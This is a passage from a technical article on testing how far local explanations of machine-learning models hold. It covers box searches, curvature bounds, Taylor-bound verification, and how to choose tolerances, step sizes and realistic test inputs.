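On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the boxes had an average volume of 10^20.9 in standardised units, compared with 10^6.2 for a simpler search that widened one side at a time. That is a difference of only about three times in the length of each side. The method used 245,000 model runs per explanation, while the simpler search used 1.7 million.

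Havasi and colleagues also tested whether the boxes could expose a misleading explanation. They used linear explanations that gave one feature zero weight, and compared a model that ignored the feature with one that used it. On all five datasets, the boxes were much narrower along that feature when the model used it. One box was narrow even though the model ignored the feature, so a narrow box is a reason to investigate the explanation but doesn't prove it is bad.

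No search of this kind can reliably find the largest box when there are many features. Havasi and colleagues prove this by constructing a set of regions where the explanation might hold that are hard to tell apart. Each region includes every point where fewer than half of the features exceed some value r. It also includes the points where one particular half of the features, and no others, exceed r. The regions differ only in which half this is, and the analyst doesn't know which one is correct.

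A model run inside one pocket gives no information about the others, so L runs can rule out at most L candidates. There are 252 candidates for 10 features and about 155 million for 30, and finding the right one takes, on average, about half as many runs as there are candidates. This is a worst case, and real models may be easier. Even in the worst case, a search can still find a smaller box that is valid.

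A box can meet the 99% guarantee even if the explanation fails for large steps. If a box extends equally far on both sides of the reference input in 30 features, the points that move every feature more than halfway to the edge fill only about a billionth of its volume. The explanation could fail at all of these points and the box would still meet the guarantee. An analyst who cares about changing all the features together should test those changes separately.

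### Proofs from the weights

Sampling can't rule out failures between the samples, but a bound on curvature can. If the gradient changes by at most C per unit of distance, the relative error in direction u is guaranteed to stay below τ up to a distance of

2τ|∇f·u| / C

This is the reliable radius for smooth models, with an upper limit C in place of the measured curvature. The difficulty is finding a C small enough to be useful. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computes such limits for deep networks with smooth activation functions, and *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* extends the approach to more general layers, including those with skip connections.

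The extended method works through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that g represents the layers so far and h the next layer. If S is a limit on slope and C a limit on curvature, then the combination h(g(x)) has a curvature of at most

C_h · S_g² + S_h · C_g

The first term is the next layer's curvature, amplified by the stretching in the layers before it. The second is the curvature accumulated through those earlier layers, amplified by the next layer.

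The limit grows quickly when layers stretch their inputs. For six layers with a curvature limit of 1 each, the total is 6 if each slope limit is 1, but 2,016 if each slope limit is 2. The true curvature may be much smaller, because the calculation assumes that the worst directions in all the layers line up. The paper reduces this gap by bounding the slopes of several layers together instead of multiplying their separate limits.

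The calculation also covers every possible input, including those far from the reference input. An "anchored" version compares other inputs only with the reference input, which is enough to bound the remainder. For the activation function tanh at an input of 2, the general slope limit is 1 and the anchored limit is 0.58. The actual slope at 2 is 0.07, so even the anchored limit is loose.

The experiments used these bounds to certify that no step of a given length could change a classification. For a normally trained six-layer network on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was zero for steps of length 0.14. Adding a penalty on the curvature bound during training raised certified accuracy to 52%, and overall accuracy stayed at 62%.

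For another network trained with the penalty, the certificates covered 47.2% of the test images, and a direct attack left 48.5% correctly classified, so the robustness of at most 1.3% of the images was in doubt. The bounds can therefore work well for networks trained to have low curvature, but an analyst explaining an ordinary network would probably learn nothing from them. The certificates also apply only to the classification, not to the size of the remainder.

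*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) also bounds how fast the Hessian changes. The method can then use the actual curvature at the reference input and bound only the cubic term, which helps most over short distances. When the bound is too loose, the software divides the region into smaller pieces and bounds each one separately.

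They tested it on a network with six inputs and about 1,400 parameters that steers a simulated quadrotor. Bounding where the aircraft could be over one second, with a tolerance of 0.001, required 435,000 pieces and took about nine minutes. An earlier method without the Hessian used 1.6 million pieces but took only slightly longer, because each piece needed less computation.

An analyst could subtract the first-order approximation from the network, which leaves the network's curvature unchanged, and use the same software to bound the remainder. But dividing a region becomes impractical with many inputs, because halving the range of every feature gives 64 pieces for six features and 2^3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

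### Choosing the tolerance, the distance and the inputs

The tolerance depends on the decision that the explanation supports, so none of these tests can determine it. For example, suppose the gradient predicts that a change will raise a loan applicant's score by 10 points. If the applicant needs 8, the conclusion that the change is enough holds for a relative error of up to 20%. If the applicant needs 9.5, it holds only up to 5%.

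The question also determines the distance that matters. For tabular data, Scholbeck and colleagues recommend a step that is meaningful in the feature's own units, such as a kilogram of body weight, and mention one standard deviation of the feature as another option. An explanation can hold over a large distance in the model's internal units and still fail before the change is large enough to matter to its user.

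Finally, the test points may not resemble real inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a model on a single feature that ranged from −5 to 5, then measured the effect of increasing it by 1. For starting values above 4, the step left the range of the training data and the measured effects became erratic. They described the model accurately, but not the relationship it had learned.

Sampling uniformly from a box or adding independent noise can also produce unrealistic inputs, such as a loan applicant with no credit history and twelve open credit cards, because it ignores how features vary together. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) suggests drawing the test point from real data and predicting the model's output there from the explanation of a nearby input. This keeps the test points realistic, but the analyst has to compute an explanation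 for each nearby input. It also measures a method's typical accuracy rather than how far one explanation holds. If the purpose is to anticipate attacks, the test should include unrealistic inputs, because an attacker can submit them.
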